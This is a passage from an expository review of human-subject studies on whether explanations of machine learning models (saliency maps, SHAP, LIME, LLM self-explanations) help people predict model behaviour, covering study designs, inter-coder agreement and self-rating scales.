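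Some of the improvement may also come from practice if the same people predict first without explanations and then with them, because they see the same material twice. Researchers can avoid this by putting different people in each condition, but they then need more participants because differences between individuals no longer cancel out. They may also need a control explanation, because any colourful map could make people pay more attention.

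Finally, if people can't look at explanations during the test, it partly measures their memory. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) measured how much difference it makes to have the explanations available. Its 340 online participants predicted how small neural networks would classify wines and mushrooms, based on six attributes of each. Some participants learned from the rules of a decision tree, some from the weights of a linear model and some from a mixture. The rules and weights approximated the whole network instead of explaining one prediction.

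With the rules on screen, participants predicted 78.7% of the mushroom classifications correctly, but from memory they got only 63.9%. For wines, the figures were 74.8% and 63.9%. Participants who learned from weights did about as well from memory as with the weights on screen. A study that always showed the explanations would have favoured rules for mushrooms, and one that always hid them would have favoured weights for wines. Both would have measured something real, but correct predictions made with a decision tree on screen show only that people can read the tree.

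These results also come from only about half of the people who started, because Bin Rawshan and colleagues excluded 300 who failed a comprehension screening.

### Film reviews and incomes

Hase and Bansal tested 32 trained undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Ten of them came back for a second round with another method and dataset. One classifier sorted excerpts from film reviews into positive and negative, and was right 81% of the time. The other used tabular records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and was right 83% of the time. The students saw one of five kinds of explanation:

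- LIME, limited to five words or table columns.
- Anchor, which gives a rule, such as the presence of one word, under which the classifier very probably gives the same answer.
- Prototype, which replaces the classifier with one that compares each input to stored cases, and shows the most similar case.
- Decision Boundary, which shows a series of small edits that leads to a different answer.
- Composite, which combines the other four.

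In the forward test, students studied 16 inputs with their true labels and the classifier's outputs, then predicted the outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 inputs with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted how altering an input would affect the classifier's output, first without and then with an explanation of the original output. The table shows the change in accuracy between the two rounds of predictions, in percentage points. Its first two columns combine both tests and its last two combine both datasets, so each answer counts once in each pair of columns.

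| | Reviews | Income | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.67% | 70.74% | 69.71% | 63.13% |
| LIME | +0.99 | +11.25* | +5.70 | +5.25 |
| Anchor | +1.71 | +5.01 | +0.86 | +5.66 |
| Prototype | +3.68 | +1.68 | −2.64 | +9.53* |
| Decision Boundary | −1.93 | +5.27 | −0.92 | +2.48 |
| Composite | +3.80 | +0.33 | −2.07 | +7.36 |

Only the two results with an asterisk, LIME's gain on the income data and Prototype's gain in counterfactual tests, were statistically significant at the 5% level. Even these are weak evidence, because twenty comparisons at that level would produce about one significant result by chance, and the 95% interval for LIME's gain runs from about 2 to 20 points.

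The null results are no more certain. The study had only about four test sessions for each pairing of method and dataset, and the intervals extend 8 to 13 points in either direction. Anchor might well improve predictions of income by 10 points, or not at all. Hase and Bansal asked readers to treat the results with caution.

Colin and colleagues criticised the fixed order of the two rounds, because no group did the second round without explanations. If people improved with practice, the explanations helped less than the table shows. But three of the five forward results are negative, so practice can't have helped much there unless some explanations made people's predictions worse.

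Two examples show details that the averages leave out. In the first, the classifier rated "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The altered version read "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two". LIME's chart gave "funny" and "moment" positive weights and "sucks" a negative one. The altered version kept the positive words and replaced "sucks" with a similar word, so a reader could infer that the classifier would still rate it positive, as it did. Five of six responses with LIME or Prototype explanations were correct, compared with three before the explanations were shown.

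In the second example, "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" became "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events". The classifier switched from positive to negative, but only 7 of 13 responses predicted this. LIME had given a baseline of 0.91 and listed five words, each with a weight below 0.04 in absolute value, so removing all five would change its estimate by less than 0.2. Someone who read this chart correctly would have predicted no switch, which was wrong. So a reader may understand an explanation and still predict wrongly, because the explanation failed to capture what the classifier was using.

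### Huskies, leaves and foxes

Colin and colleagues ran a much larger study of saliency maps. They collected data from 1,150 Mechanical Turk workers and analysed the 723 who passed their screening, about 30 per condition. The study had three tasks:

- Telling huskies from wolves, with a network that relied on the background, as in the LIME paper.
- Telling apart two families of leaves that differ in fine details such as their veins and edges. Lay people would struggle to do this on their own.
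- Telling red foxes from kit foxes, with ResNet50, which often confuses the two in the ImageNet photographs.

Each worker did one task under one condition. In each of three sessions, workers studied five pictures with the network's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new pictures shown without explanations. The training examples stayed available, so workers didn't have to memorise them. The network was wrong on half of the husky and fox pictures, so recognising the animal didn't help workers predict its answer.

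The baseline group saw no explanations. A second group saw control maps, which marked the eye-catching parts of each picture without using the network. The other six groups each saw maps from one attribution method: gradient saliency, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM, occlusion or gradient × input. Occlusion covers one patch of the picture at a time and records how the class score changes. Gradient × input is the closest of the six to relevance propagation and matches one version of it under certain conditions.

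Colin and colleagues measured the benefit of an explanation by dividing people's accuracy with it by people's accuracy without it. After $K$ training examples, the score is

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\big(\psi^{(K)}(x)=f(x)\big)}{P\big(\psi^{(0)}(x)=f(x)\big)}$$

where $f(x)$ is the network's answer, $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ is the prediction of a person who trained with explanations, and $\psi^{(0)}(x)$ is the prediction of a person who trained on the same pictures without them. A score above 1 means that explanations helped. For Grad-CAM on the huskies, the three sessions give

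$$\frac{77.6}{55.7}\approx 1.39,\qquad \frac{85.7}{66.2}\approx 1.29,\qquad \frac{84.1}{62.9}\approx 1.34$$

The overall Utility score is the area under the curve through these values, and simply averaging the values gives the published figure of 1.34. Asterisks in the table mark methods that were significantly better than no explanation.

| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
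| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient saliency | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |

The husky result is the best evidence so far that people can learn something about a network from saliency maps. Grad-CAM raised the accuracy of people's predictions by about 20 points in every session, on pictures they had not seen explained. The control maps didn't help, so the gain did not come simply from looking at a heatmap. The original husky experiment could not show this because it had no control group.

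No method was best on every dataset. Gradient saliency tied for last among the six methods on the huskies and for first on the leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that the map's level of detail has to suit the feature. Grad-CAM's coarse blobs show a snowy background well, while gradient saliency breaks it up into specks. On a leaf, where the network uses veins and edges, fine specks are more useful because blobs cover too much.

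Utility scores are hard to compare across tasks because the maximum depends on how well people do without explanations. On the leaves, people without explanations got 70.1%, 76.8% and 78.6% right in the three sessions, so even perfect predictions would give a Utility of only 1.33, which is below Grad-CAM's score on the huskies. The overall score also doesn't show how results changed between sessions. On the leaves, the lead of people who saw Grad-CAM explanations shrank from 11.8 points in the first session to 3.8 in the last, mostly because the people without explanations improved. The maps may have sped up learning on this task that would have happened anyway from examples.

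No method beat the baseline on the foxes. The scores below 1 don't show that the maps made people's predictions worse, because the differences between conditions were not significant.

### Where the network looks and what it sees there

Colin and colleagues suggest that saliency maps failed on foxes because they show where the evidence is, but not what the network has detected there. If a map highlights an ear, the reader doesn't know whether the network responds to its size, colour or pointed tip. This is a serious problem when both classes have similar ears, but a minor one when the marked regions look obviously different, like snow and grass.

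To test this, they cut out the patches that each method ranked as most important and calculated how similar the patches from the two classes looked, using a measure that approximates human judgements of similarity. If their account is right, greater similarity should go with lower Utility.

The results for the huskies fit the account very well. Grad-CAM had the lowest similarity (0.241) and the highest Utility, and among the other five methods, the higher a method's similarity, the lower its Utility. On the foxes, all six methods had high similarity, between 0.378 and 0.410. Colin and colleagues suggest that there may be a level of similarity above which maps stop helping.

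The results for the leaves fit this pattern much less well. Integrated gradients had a similarity of 0.411 there, higher than any method on the foxes, and still helped people significantly, so any threshold must vary by task. In the husky task, the similarity score may also partly reflect how well each map found the right region. The network used the background, so a map that correctly marked the background would produce dissimilar patches, while one that strayed onto the animals would produce more similar ones.

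There may also have been no simple rule to learn about the foxes. The network misclassified half of the pictures, and after 15 examples people without explanations still got only 58.8% right. If the network confuses the foxes for many small reasons, telling people which features it uses wouldn't help them either. Researchers could test the "where but not what" account directly by adding a short description of the relevant feature to each map and checking whether people's predictions improved. Without such a test, the account is plausible but not established.

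### What people already know about the task

A person who can predict the network's mistakes on huskies has two kinds of knowledge, about dogs and about the network. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, built a formal argument on this distinction. They describe three things that a person might understand:

- The task, a function $f$ that gives the true answer for each input.
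- The model, a function $g$ that gives the model's answer.
- The model's errors, $z(X) = \mathbb{I}[f(X) \neq g(X)]$, which equals 1 when the model is wrong and 0 when it is right.

People's approximations of all three depend on their intuitions about the task. A loan officer, for instance, knows that missed payments are a bad sign. Chen and colleagues use causal diagrams to trace what could change these approximations. They add an operation called "show", which makes something visible to the person. Someone who is shown the model's prediction knows the model's output for that input, but not whether it is correct.

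Two theorems concern explanations derived only from the model. According to the first, such an explanation can improve people's understanding of what the model will answer when the prediction is hidden. According to the second, when the prediction is visible, the explanation cannot improve people's understanding of the true answer or of the model's errors unless they also draw on intuitions about the task.

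They give the example of an alien who knows no human language and has to sort texts by topic. If an explanation highlights "basketball" in a text the model classified as sports, the alien can learn that the model associates this string of characters with this category. But unlike a human reader, who would recognise a bad association at once, the alien cannot judge whether the association is sensible, so it cannot tell when the model is likely to be wrong.

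Chen and colleagues' argument depends heavily on the assumptions that the displayed prediction is the best one the model can give and that the explanation contains nothing from outside the model. Given those assumptions, it is not very surprising that the explanation adds nothing about the truth. The first theorem describes what is possible for someone who uses the available information rationally, so it gives no reason to expect that a particular heatmap will help a particular person.

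Still, the distinction shows that simulation tests measure knowledge of $g$. The alien could get a perfect score on one without knowing anything about sports. Similarly, someone who has memorised the lender's formula can predict every decision without any idea which applicants will repay. Finding out whether explanations help people catch a model's mistakes requires a separate test.

Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 242 people estimated from someone's age and education whether that person earned more than $50,000. Participants saw a model's prediction and which of the two features had supposedly mattered more. They agreed with the model 70.64% of the time when the features were labelled only "A" and "B", and 54.32% of the time when they could see the real names. Among the 70 participants with the expected intuitions about income, agreement was 90.71% when the explanation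 highlighted education and 83.57% when it highlighted age, although the model's predictions were the same. Explanations that matched people's intuitions were therefore more persuasive. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not directly test the theorems. It also measured agreement rather than correct prediction.

### Text detectors, language models and newer results

Later simulation studies have also found small or inconsistent benefits. Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024), in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, had people predict the output of classifiers that detect machine-written text. People predicted slightly better after seeing SHAP or Anchor explanations, but neither gain was significant. After seeing LIME explanations, they did significantly worse, by 13.12%. LIME had been the most successful method on Hase and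 Bansal's income data, so a method's success on one kind of data doesn't reliably predict its success on another.

Hong and Roth's *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applied counterfactual simulation to GPT-4, by then an old language model. The 28 participants saw a yes/no question with GPT-4's answer and predicted its answer to an altered question, first without and then with GPT-4's written explanation of its original answer. The explanations made participants much more confident, raising their average rating from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. These explanations are text that the model writes about itself, not feature attributions, so the result doesn't carry over directly to heatmaps.

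How the questions were altered affected accuracy more than the explanations did. When the alteration added background facts, explanations raised accuracy from 76% to 82%. When it reversed something the original question took for granted, they raised accuracy from 36% to 40%, which is still worse than guessing. For questions that language models had altered freely, explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. A researcher could therefore make explanations look useful or useless by choosing different alterations. The participants' written reasons suggest that explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question, and sometimes hurt when they included a convincing detail that was irrelevant to the new answer.

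Bin Rawshan and colleagues also found that counterfactual tasks were harder than forward ones. They used Doshi-Velez and Kim's original version, in which participants had to change one attribute so that the network gave the other answer. On the wine data, participants succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with rules. Every group saw explanations, so the study shows which kind worked better but not how much either helped.

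None of these later studies repeats the saliency-map experiment on a newer image network. Baer and colleagues used forward simulation with heatmaps in 2026, but on time series and a simulated classifier. The husky, leaf and fox results therefore cover only older networks such as Inception and ResNet50.

### What a correct prediction leaves open

Suppose someone studies the toy lender and concludes that it grants a loan to anyone with at least three years in their job. This person would correctly predict that the applicant with four years gets her loan and that the average applicant, with two years, doesn't, even though the lender also considers income and missed payments. A test would reveal the mistake only if it included someone for whom the rule fails, such as an applicant with an income of 1, four years in her job and three missed payments. The rule predicts that she gets a loan, but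 the lender refuses her because her score is 2 + 4 − 9 = −3.

The husky test has the same limitation. Ribeiro and colleagues' network labelled a picture "wolf" if it had snow or any other light background at the bottom. A person who had learned only "snow means wolf" would predict the network's output correctly for most photographs, and would go wrong only on something like a husky on pale sand. Researchers can design test items that expose such mistakes if they can guess the mistakes in advance, but randomly chosen items may not expose them.

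People can also understand how a model works and still fail to predict its output. Before their main experiment, Bin Rawshan and colleagues had 24 students think aloud while they used the explanations. Some students who saw weights multiplied each one by the attribute's value and added up the results, which is the correct procedure. One of them said the exact arithmetic was too complicated when the total came close to zero. Others ignored the size of the weights and only remembered whether each attribute counted for or against. In the counterfactual task, some students repeated a change they had made on an earlier trial.

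The student who gave up on the arithmetic understood the explanation better than those who remembered only the signs, but could easily have scored lower. The researchers learned this by asking the students what they were doing, and could not have learned it from the scores alone.

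## What do people take an explanation to mean?

Researchers can find out what people take an explanation to mean by asking them to think aloud or by interviewing them. If someone says in an interview that a feature "matters", the researcher can follow up by asking whether the feature raised the score or whether changing it would change the decision. An open question in an online study allows no follow-up, but hundreds of people can answer it.

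For the toy lender, researchers could ask people what the +3 next to "missed payments" in the SHAP chart means. One person might correctly write that the applicant has missed fewer payments than most, while others might mistakenly write that missing payments helps or that she has missed three.

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. The interviewees saw three explanations of one decision: a SHAP chart, a counterfactual (changes that would have led to a different decision) and a curve of how the score varies with one feature. The researchers asked them for information, only some of which the explanations contained.

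People generally read the charts correctly, but when a chart lacked the information they were looking for, they often failed to notice and invented a plausible way of getting it from the chart. For instance, they treated how a curve looked as evidence of how important the feature was. A quiz about what the charts show would not have revealed these mistakes. Nine interviews are too few to show how common they are.

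### Turning free text into numbers

To compare groups, researchers have to turn written answers into counts. They use a codebook, which lists the categories and the rules for what belongs in each. They either fix the categories beforehand (deductive coding) or develop them while reading the answers (inductive coding). Ideally, two people code the answers independently, compare results and settle disagreements.

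Baer and colleagues could code answers deductively because they had simulated the classifier and knew its rule, which was to check whether one stretch of a curve contained a peak or a valley. Coders marked an answer "correct" if it named the local peaks or valleys, "incorrect" if it named something else, such as the overall trend, and "none" if the participant reported no pattern or described only the heatmap. With these codes, the researchers found people who predicted well but named the wrong rule.

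The two coders gave 173 of the 200 answers the same code, which is 86.5%. But even coders who assigned codes at random would sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each coder uses each category. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Baer and colleagues reported a kappa of .745, and rearranging the formula gives the chance agreement:

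$$p_e = \frac{p_o - \kappa}{1 - \kappa} = \frac{.865 - .745}{1 - .745} \approx .47$$

The final counts fit this. After discussion, the coders classified 37 answers as correct, 126 as incorrect and 37 as "none". Two people assigning codes at random in those proportions would agree on about 47% of the answers (.185² + .63² + .185² ≈ .47). The coders' agreement was roughly 39.5 percentage points above that, out of a possible 53.

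Raw agreement is especially misleading when one category is rare. Baer and colleagues also coded whether each of the 200 answers described only the heatmap, and 23 did. The coders agreed on 97% of the answers, but coding every answer "no" would have matched 88.5% of the final codes. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was .841.

A high kappa shows that the coders agree with each other, but they could all have misunderstood the writer. As Baer and colleagues acknowledge, coders may accept a brief mention of "peaks" from someone who doesn't understand the rule. The codebook can also be strict in ways that participants don't know about. Some participants saw heatmaps designed to miss part of the correct stretch, so they could describe the highlighted area accurately and still be coded "incorrect".

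### What relevance maps made people notice

Alqaraawi and colleagues combined written answers with a prediction task. Their 64 participants, all with a technical background, studied VGG16, a network the researchers had trained to recognise 20 kinds of object in photographs. The researchers chose not to train it to the best possible accuracy, so that they could see whether people could learn its weaknesses as well as its strengths. The saliency maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation. In pilot sessions, most people had preferred its outlines of objects to LIME's patches.

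Each participant worked through 14 new photographs, seven for "cat" and seven for "horse". Each one came with 12 similar photographs from the training data. The network had correctly detected the animal in six of these, missed it in three, and detected an animal that wasn't there in three. Participants listed two or three features they thought the network was sensitive to and two or three they thought it ignored. Then they predicted whether it would detect the animal in the new photograph.

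Half of the participants saw saliency maps for the 12 examples. Half of each group also saw bar charts of the network's ten highest class scores. Nobody saw a map for the photograph they had to make a prediction about, so the maps couldn't reveal the answer.

People with maps predicted 60.7% of the outcomes correctly, compared with 55.1% for people without them (p = 0.045). Over 14 photographs, the maps added less than one correct prediction (8.5 compared with 7.7). The class scores had no significant effect, and neither the maps nor the scores changed how confident people were.

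The network's mistakes remained hard to foresee. Across all groups, people correctly predicted the network's response for 79.4% of the animals it found, but for 46.9% of its false alarms and 36.7% of the animals it missed. They expected the network to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in only 42.9%.

The paper's conclusion gives different figures for the mistakes, 49.2% for false alarms and 43.8% for missed animals, without explaining why. These may describe only the people who saw maps. Together with 79.4% for the animals the network found, they would average 60.6%, almost exactly that group's score. If so, the maps' small benefit came mainly on photographs the network got wrong. But Alqaraawi and colleagues warn against firm conclusions about individual outcome types, because they did not fully balance the order of the tasks and included no photographs in which the network correctly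 reported no animal.

The maps affected the written answers much more. Two of the researchers coded these inductively, then agreed on a shared codebook. It separated features on or near the animal that a map could highlight, such as ears, legs, fur, its outline or a saddle, from general attributes such as lighting, contrast, blur and background. The researchers calculated the share of each participant's features that a map could highlight, so that people who wrote a lot wouldn't dominate the results. This share averaged 54.6% without maps and 83.9% with them. For horses, people with maps mentioned legs, tail, belly and outline more often, and colour and background less often, than people without maps.

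The maps influenced what people noticed, but the study had no independent evidence of what VGG16 was using. If a photograph's brightness affected the network, a map couldn't show this, because brightness isn't located in any one part of the picture. Alqaraawi and colleagues suggest, but don't claim to have shown, that maps may prime people to neglect such attributes. A higher share of ears and legs among the features people listed could mean that they added these features or that they dropped lighting and background. They had room for only two or three features, so they probably did some of both.

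The two groups also overlap more than their labels suggest. The codebook counts background as a general attribute, but maps can highlight background objects, such as the rails beneath a train in one of the paper's examples.

Many participants misunderstood the question about ignored features, so the researchers had to discard the answers. Those answers could have shown whether the maps led people to rule out lighting or background.

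### How data scientists read SHAP plots

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) studied data scientists, who might be expected to read explanations better because they build classifiers. They used two tools, the standard SHAP software and one that fits generalised additive models. These models add up a separate function of each feature, so software can draw a feature's whole effect as a curve. The loan formula is a very simple additive model.

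Kaur and colleagues interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about common problems in their work. They then built six such problems into a task that used census records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. For example, to imitate carelessly filled-in missing values, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, which made the predictions jump at 38.

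Eleven other data scientists explored the data and a model with one of the tools. Kaur and colleagues gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion, but participants still identified only 2.5 of the six problems on average. Four questioned the jump at 38, and only one noticed that the same kind of employer appeared under three names. On average, participants rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

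One participant who noticed the jump said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." This person had read the plot correctly, since the model did predict higher incomes at 38, but mistakenly treated the plot as a justification of what the model had learned. Others trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available. But one participant lost confidence in SHAP after realising that its values were easy to misinterpret.

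The researchers then surveyed people with machine learning experience and kept 197 responses after removing 56 unusable ones. Participants had access to a tutorial and, among other things, had to describe what the axes of each plot represented. Three of the researchers coded the answers until they agreed completely. The table shows the results for the axis with the SHAP value or the additive model's score.

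| Description of the score axis | Plot of one prediction | Plot of one feature | Plot of the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Partly accurate | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| Repeated the axis title | 23.4% | 43.0% | 48.2% |
| Showed no understanding | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48.0% |

People in the last row often thought the score was the person's true class or the model's prediction. The survey took 44 minutes on average, so some people who merely copied "SHAP value" from the axis may have been saving time and may have known more than the table shows, but that doesn't explain why others gave wrong descriptions.

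About half of the participants saw plots in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident than the others that the model was reasonable, but they did not express significantly more suspicion in their written answers or rate the model as significantly less ready for use. Across all groups, about two thirds gave it a high rating for readiness. The two coders agreed perfectly on which answers showed suspicion (a kappa of 1), but this is limited evidence of reliability because it came from only 12% of the responses, or about 24 people.

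Participants who used the additive model answered multiple-choice questions about the plots more accurately than SHAP users and reported less mental effort. The SHAP plots explained a different model, so the two groups differed in more than the type of plot they saw. People with more machine learning experience read the plots better and were less willing to deploy the model.

*The explanation dialogues* (2025) asked experts about explanations under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and found similar unease about SHAP plots. Two participants called them "possible cognitively misleading", and others found the design confusing.

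### Why long words look more important

Highlighted text seems easier to read than a SHAP plot because readers only have to see which words have the strongest colour. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested whether people understand this highlighting correctly. They showed 50 Mechanical Turk workers 150 short review sentences with words shaded in red. Workers rated from 1 to 7 how important they thought one word in each sentence had been to the model.

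Because the shades were random, long words, for example, were no darker than short ones on average, so any effect of length had to come from the readers. No shade has a single correct rating, so Schuff and colleagues fitted a statistical model to estimate how much each property of a word shifted its rating when the shade stayed the same. The model also allowed for some people giving higher ratings than others.

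Shade had by far the largest effect, so people were using the explanation. But ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters, then fell. Words in longer sentences got lower ratings, and emotionally charged words got higher ones. Ratings rose gradually over the 150 sentences.

A long word has a larger coloured area, which may explain part of the length effect, but area can't explain the effect of emotional words. Schuff and colleagues suggest that people instead answered the easier question of how important the word was to their own judgement of the review. Some of the workers' comments support this. One worker didn't see why a full stop would matter and rated it 3, although it was shaded red. Another wrote that they chose 3 because the word had the third-darkest shade in its sentence, which suggests that people compared shades with each other rather than judging them on a fixed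 scale.

Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, and then with 60 people and real attributions from integrated gradients. Word length affected the ratings in all three studies. The effect of sentence length and the gradual rise in ratings recurred in the German study but not in the integrated gradients study, where the effect of emotional words did not recur either. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) again found an effect of word length, using SHAP values on Wikipedia texts, and found that the surrounding words influence how important a word seems.

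The study with integrated gradients also tested two corrections. One made words paler if the statistical model predicted that people would overrate them, and darker if it predicted that people would underrate them. The other replaced the shading with bars of the same width for every word. The bars removed the effect of word length. The colour correction removed the gradual change in ratings, but it caused word length to distort ratings in a different way. Most of the other distortions remained with both methods. In particular, people still judged words relative to the rest of the sentence, even though the bars had a fixed top and bottom.

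A slightly inflated rating for a long word would rarely lead anyone to a badly wrong conclusion about a classifier, so these distortions are less serious than data scientists mistaking a SHAP value for a prediction. But they show that people can misread an explanation even when it is about as simple as possible.

### Common misreadings

People often treat attributions as causes. One of Kaur and colleagues' survey participants approved of the model's higher predictions for widowed people because they are "more likely to inherit assets". The participant made up this cause to fit the plot, which contained nothing about inheritance. A related mistake is to treat attributions as advice. Xuan and colleagues give the example of a reader who sees that a feature counted against an applicant and wrongly concludes that increasing it would help.

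Even the size of an attribution can change while the model's decisions stay the same. Kumar and colleagues show that Shapley values depend on whether the data contain the same information twice. Suppose the lender's records hold missed payments in two identical columns. Under the conditional reading of SHAP, the two columns split the original value of 3 and get 1.5 each, so years in job, at 2, has the longest bar, although the lender's decisions have not changed. Kaur and colleagues planted this problem in their data by including education twice, and only three of the 11 data scientists noticed it.

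Several earlier studies cited by Xuan and colleagues found that people also take an explanation of one decision as a description of the whole model. The loan applicant's 0 for income could easily be misread this way. Some generalising is legitimate, and most forward simulation tests require it, but the explanation doesn't show how far its numbers apply to other cases. Alqaraawi and colleagues point out that a saliency map doesn't show how much the score would drop without a highlighted feature, or whether that feature only matters together with others.

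Many readers probably ignore the baseline too. Without knowing the baseline, they can't interpret the sign of the +3 in the loan applicant's SHAP chart. More than half of Kaur and colleagues' participants couldn't say what the score in a plot of one prediction represented, so they probably didn't know what it was measured from. This is an inference, because the published results don't include a direct question about the baseline.

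Alqaraawi and colleagues noticed that saliency maps were of little use when the network had failed to find an animal, because they usually highlighted very little. A saliency map shows only the evidence the network found, so if the network missed a horse because it didn't detect some feature, the map can't show which feature that was.

The same thing can happen with the loan formula. If the applicant had only just started her job, her score would be −1 and the lender would refuse her. The charts would then look like this:

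| Explanation | Income | Years in job | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation | 2 | 0 | −3 |
| SHAP | 0 | −2 | +3 |

In the relevance chart, years in job has a score of zero, as if it had played no part, although it is the only difference between this applicant and the one who got the loan. In the SHAP chart, its score is −2 because the average applicant has two years. Whether missing evidence shows up therefore depends on the baseline, and a useful baseline is much less obvious for photographs.

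### What helps people read explanations correctly?

These studies offer little evidence that training corrects people's misunderstandings of explanations. Kaur and colleagues' participants described the plots badly even though they had a tutorial. The tutorial may still have helped somewhat, since the study had no group without one for comparison. Practice does change how people read highlighted text. In the German study by Schuff and colleagues, ratings levelled off after about half of the sentences, which suggests that people had settled on a consistent way of using the scale, but not necessarily a more accurate one.

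Another approach is to add text. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) compared SHAP charts alone, charts with generic text and charts with generated text tailored to the context. Lay people rated the charts easier to understand with text, especially contextual text, while experts saw little difference between the two kinds of text. These were only ratings, and fluent text could make a chart feel clearer without correcting a misreading. Alqaraawi and colleagues recommend adding information about the model as a whole to saliency maps, such as how sensitive its outputs are to a given feature, but they did not test this.

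More explanations may not be enough either. Xuan and colleagues offered their interviewees further explanations through a dashboard and through a chatbot that chose a suitable explanation for each question, but neither reliably corrected existing misreadings. Someone can get the right answer from a new chart and still believe the old chart supported their earlier conclusion.

The researchers therefore built another chatbot, the Explanation Navigator. When a user's question goes beyond the current explanation, it points this out and describes why the conclusion doesn't follow. It then provides an explanation that does answer the question. In an online study with 316 participants, it significantly improved people's ability to recognise unsupported conclusions, both for feature attributions and for curves of a single feature. This is the most direct evidence here that a misreading of an explanation's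 scope can be corrected. (Xuan and colleagues call explanations that invite such misreadings "leaky", which has nothing to do with leakage in simulation tests.)

A fixed note under the SHAP chart would be much cheaper than a chatbot. It could state that the bars compare this applicant with the average and don't show what she should change. The Navigator's results make such a note worth testing, but it might help less than the Navigator, which also responds to the user's own question and adds a second explanation.

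## Do people's own ratings show whether they understood?

Asking people whether they understood an explanation is much quicker than interviewing them or coding their written answers. Researchers usually have participants rate their agreement with statements on a five- or seven-point scale, or choose which of two explanations they prefer. The table shows some typical items. The first comes from a questionnaire proposed in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018). The others come from an experiment on judging the fat content of meals, reported in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020).

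| Intended measure | Item |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | "This explanation of how the [software, algorithm, tool] works has sufficient detail." |
| Perceived understanding | "I understand how the AI made this recommendation." |
| Trust | "I trust this AI to assess the fat content of food." |
| Perceived helpfulness | "This AI helped me assess the percent fat content." |
| Preference | A choice between two AIs that explain themselves differently |

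When people rate an explanation on these five items, they may partly be reporting a single overall impression. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) compared ratings of satisfaction, completeness, trust, fairness and other qualities across 30 scenarios. Scenarios that scored well on one quality usually scored well on most of the others.

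Studies still commonly report self-ratings as a main result. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that explanations written by a language model significantly raised people's ratings of how well they understood an AI's decisions. Higher ratings don't show whether people understood the decisions.

### The Explanation Satisfaction Scale

Hoffman and colleagues define explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users *feel* that they understand a system. On their scale, users rate eight statements from 1 to 5. The first six cover whether users understand how the tool works, whether the explanation is satisfying, detailed enough and complete, and whether it tells them how to use the tool and helps with their goals. The last two cover whether the explanation shows how accurate the tool is and when to trust it. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), for example, uses the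 scale alongside a separate trust questionnaire.

The evidence that the scale is valid is thin. Hoffman and colleagues first asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable AI researchers whether each of nine draft statements was essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. They converted the share of "essential" and "useful" answers to a score between −1 and 1, where 0 means that half of the raters approved. The averages for different professional groups ranged from 0.43 to 0.60, and some fell below the threshold of 0.50 that the paper cites. (A score of 0.43 corresponds to about 72% approval.)

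They then dropped a statement about irrelevant details because many raters found it confusing. It was the only statement that a satisfied user would disagree with, so someone who agrees with everything now gets a perfect score. The scale's high internal consistency (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86) means that each person tends to answer the statements similarly, which could partly reflect a habit of agreeing.

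In a second test, eight volunteers rated good and bad explanations of things like cruise control. The bad ones were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some errors. Good explanations averaged 42.75 and bad ones 30.00, but the difference was not significant at the 5% level. The published scale only goes up to 40, so the volunteers must have used a different version.

Neither test checked whether people with higher scores understood more. Hoffman and colleagues recommend measuring users' understanding separately, and only hypothesise that satisfying explanations improve it.

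### Explanations without content

If ratings measure understanding, an explanation with no information should get a low rating. The idea for this test comes from a 1978 experiment in which a researcher asked to jump the queue at a library photocopier. When the researcher had only a few pages to copy, 60% of people agreed if given no reason, and 94% agreed if the researcher claimed to be in a rush. But 93% also agreed if given the uninformative reason "because I have to make copies".

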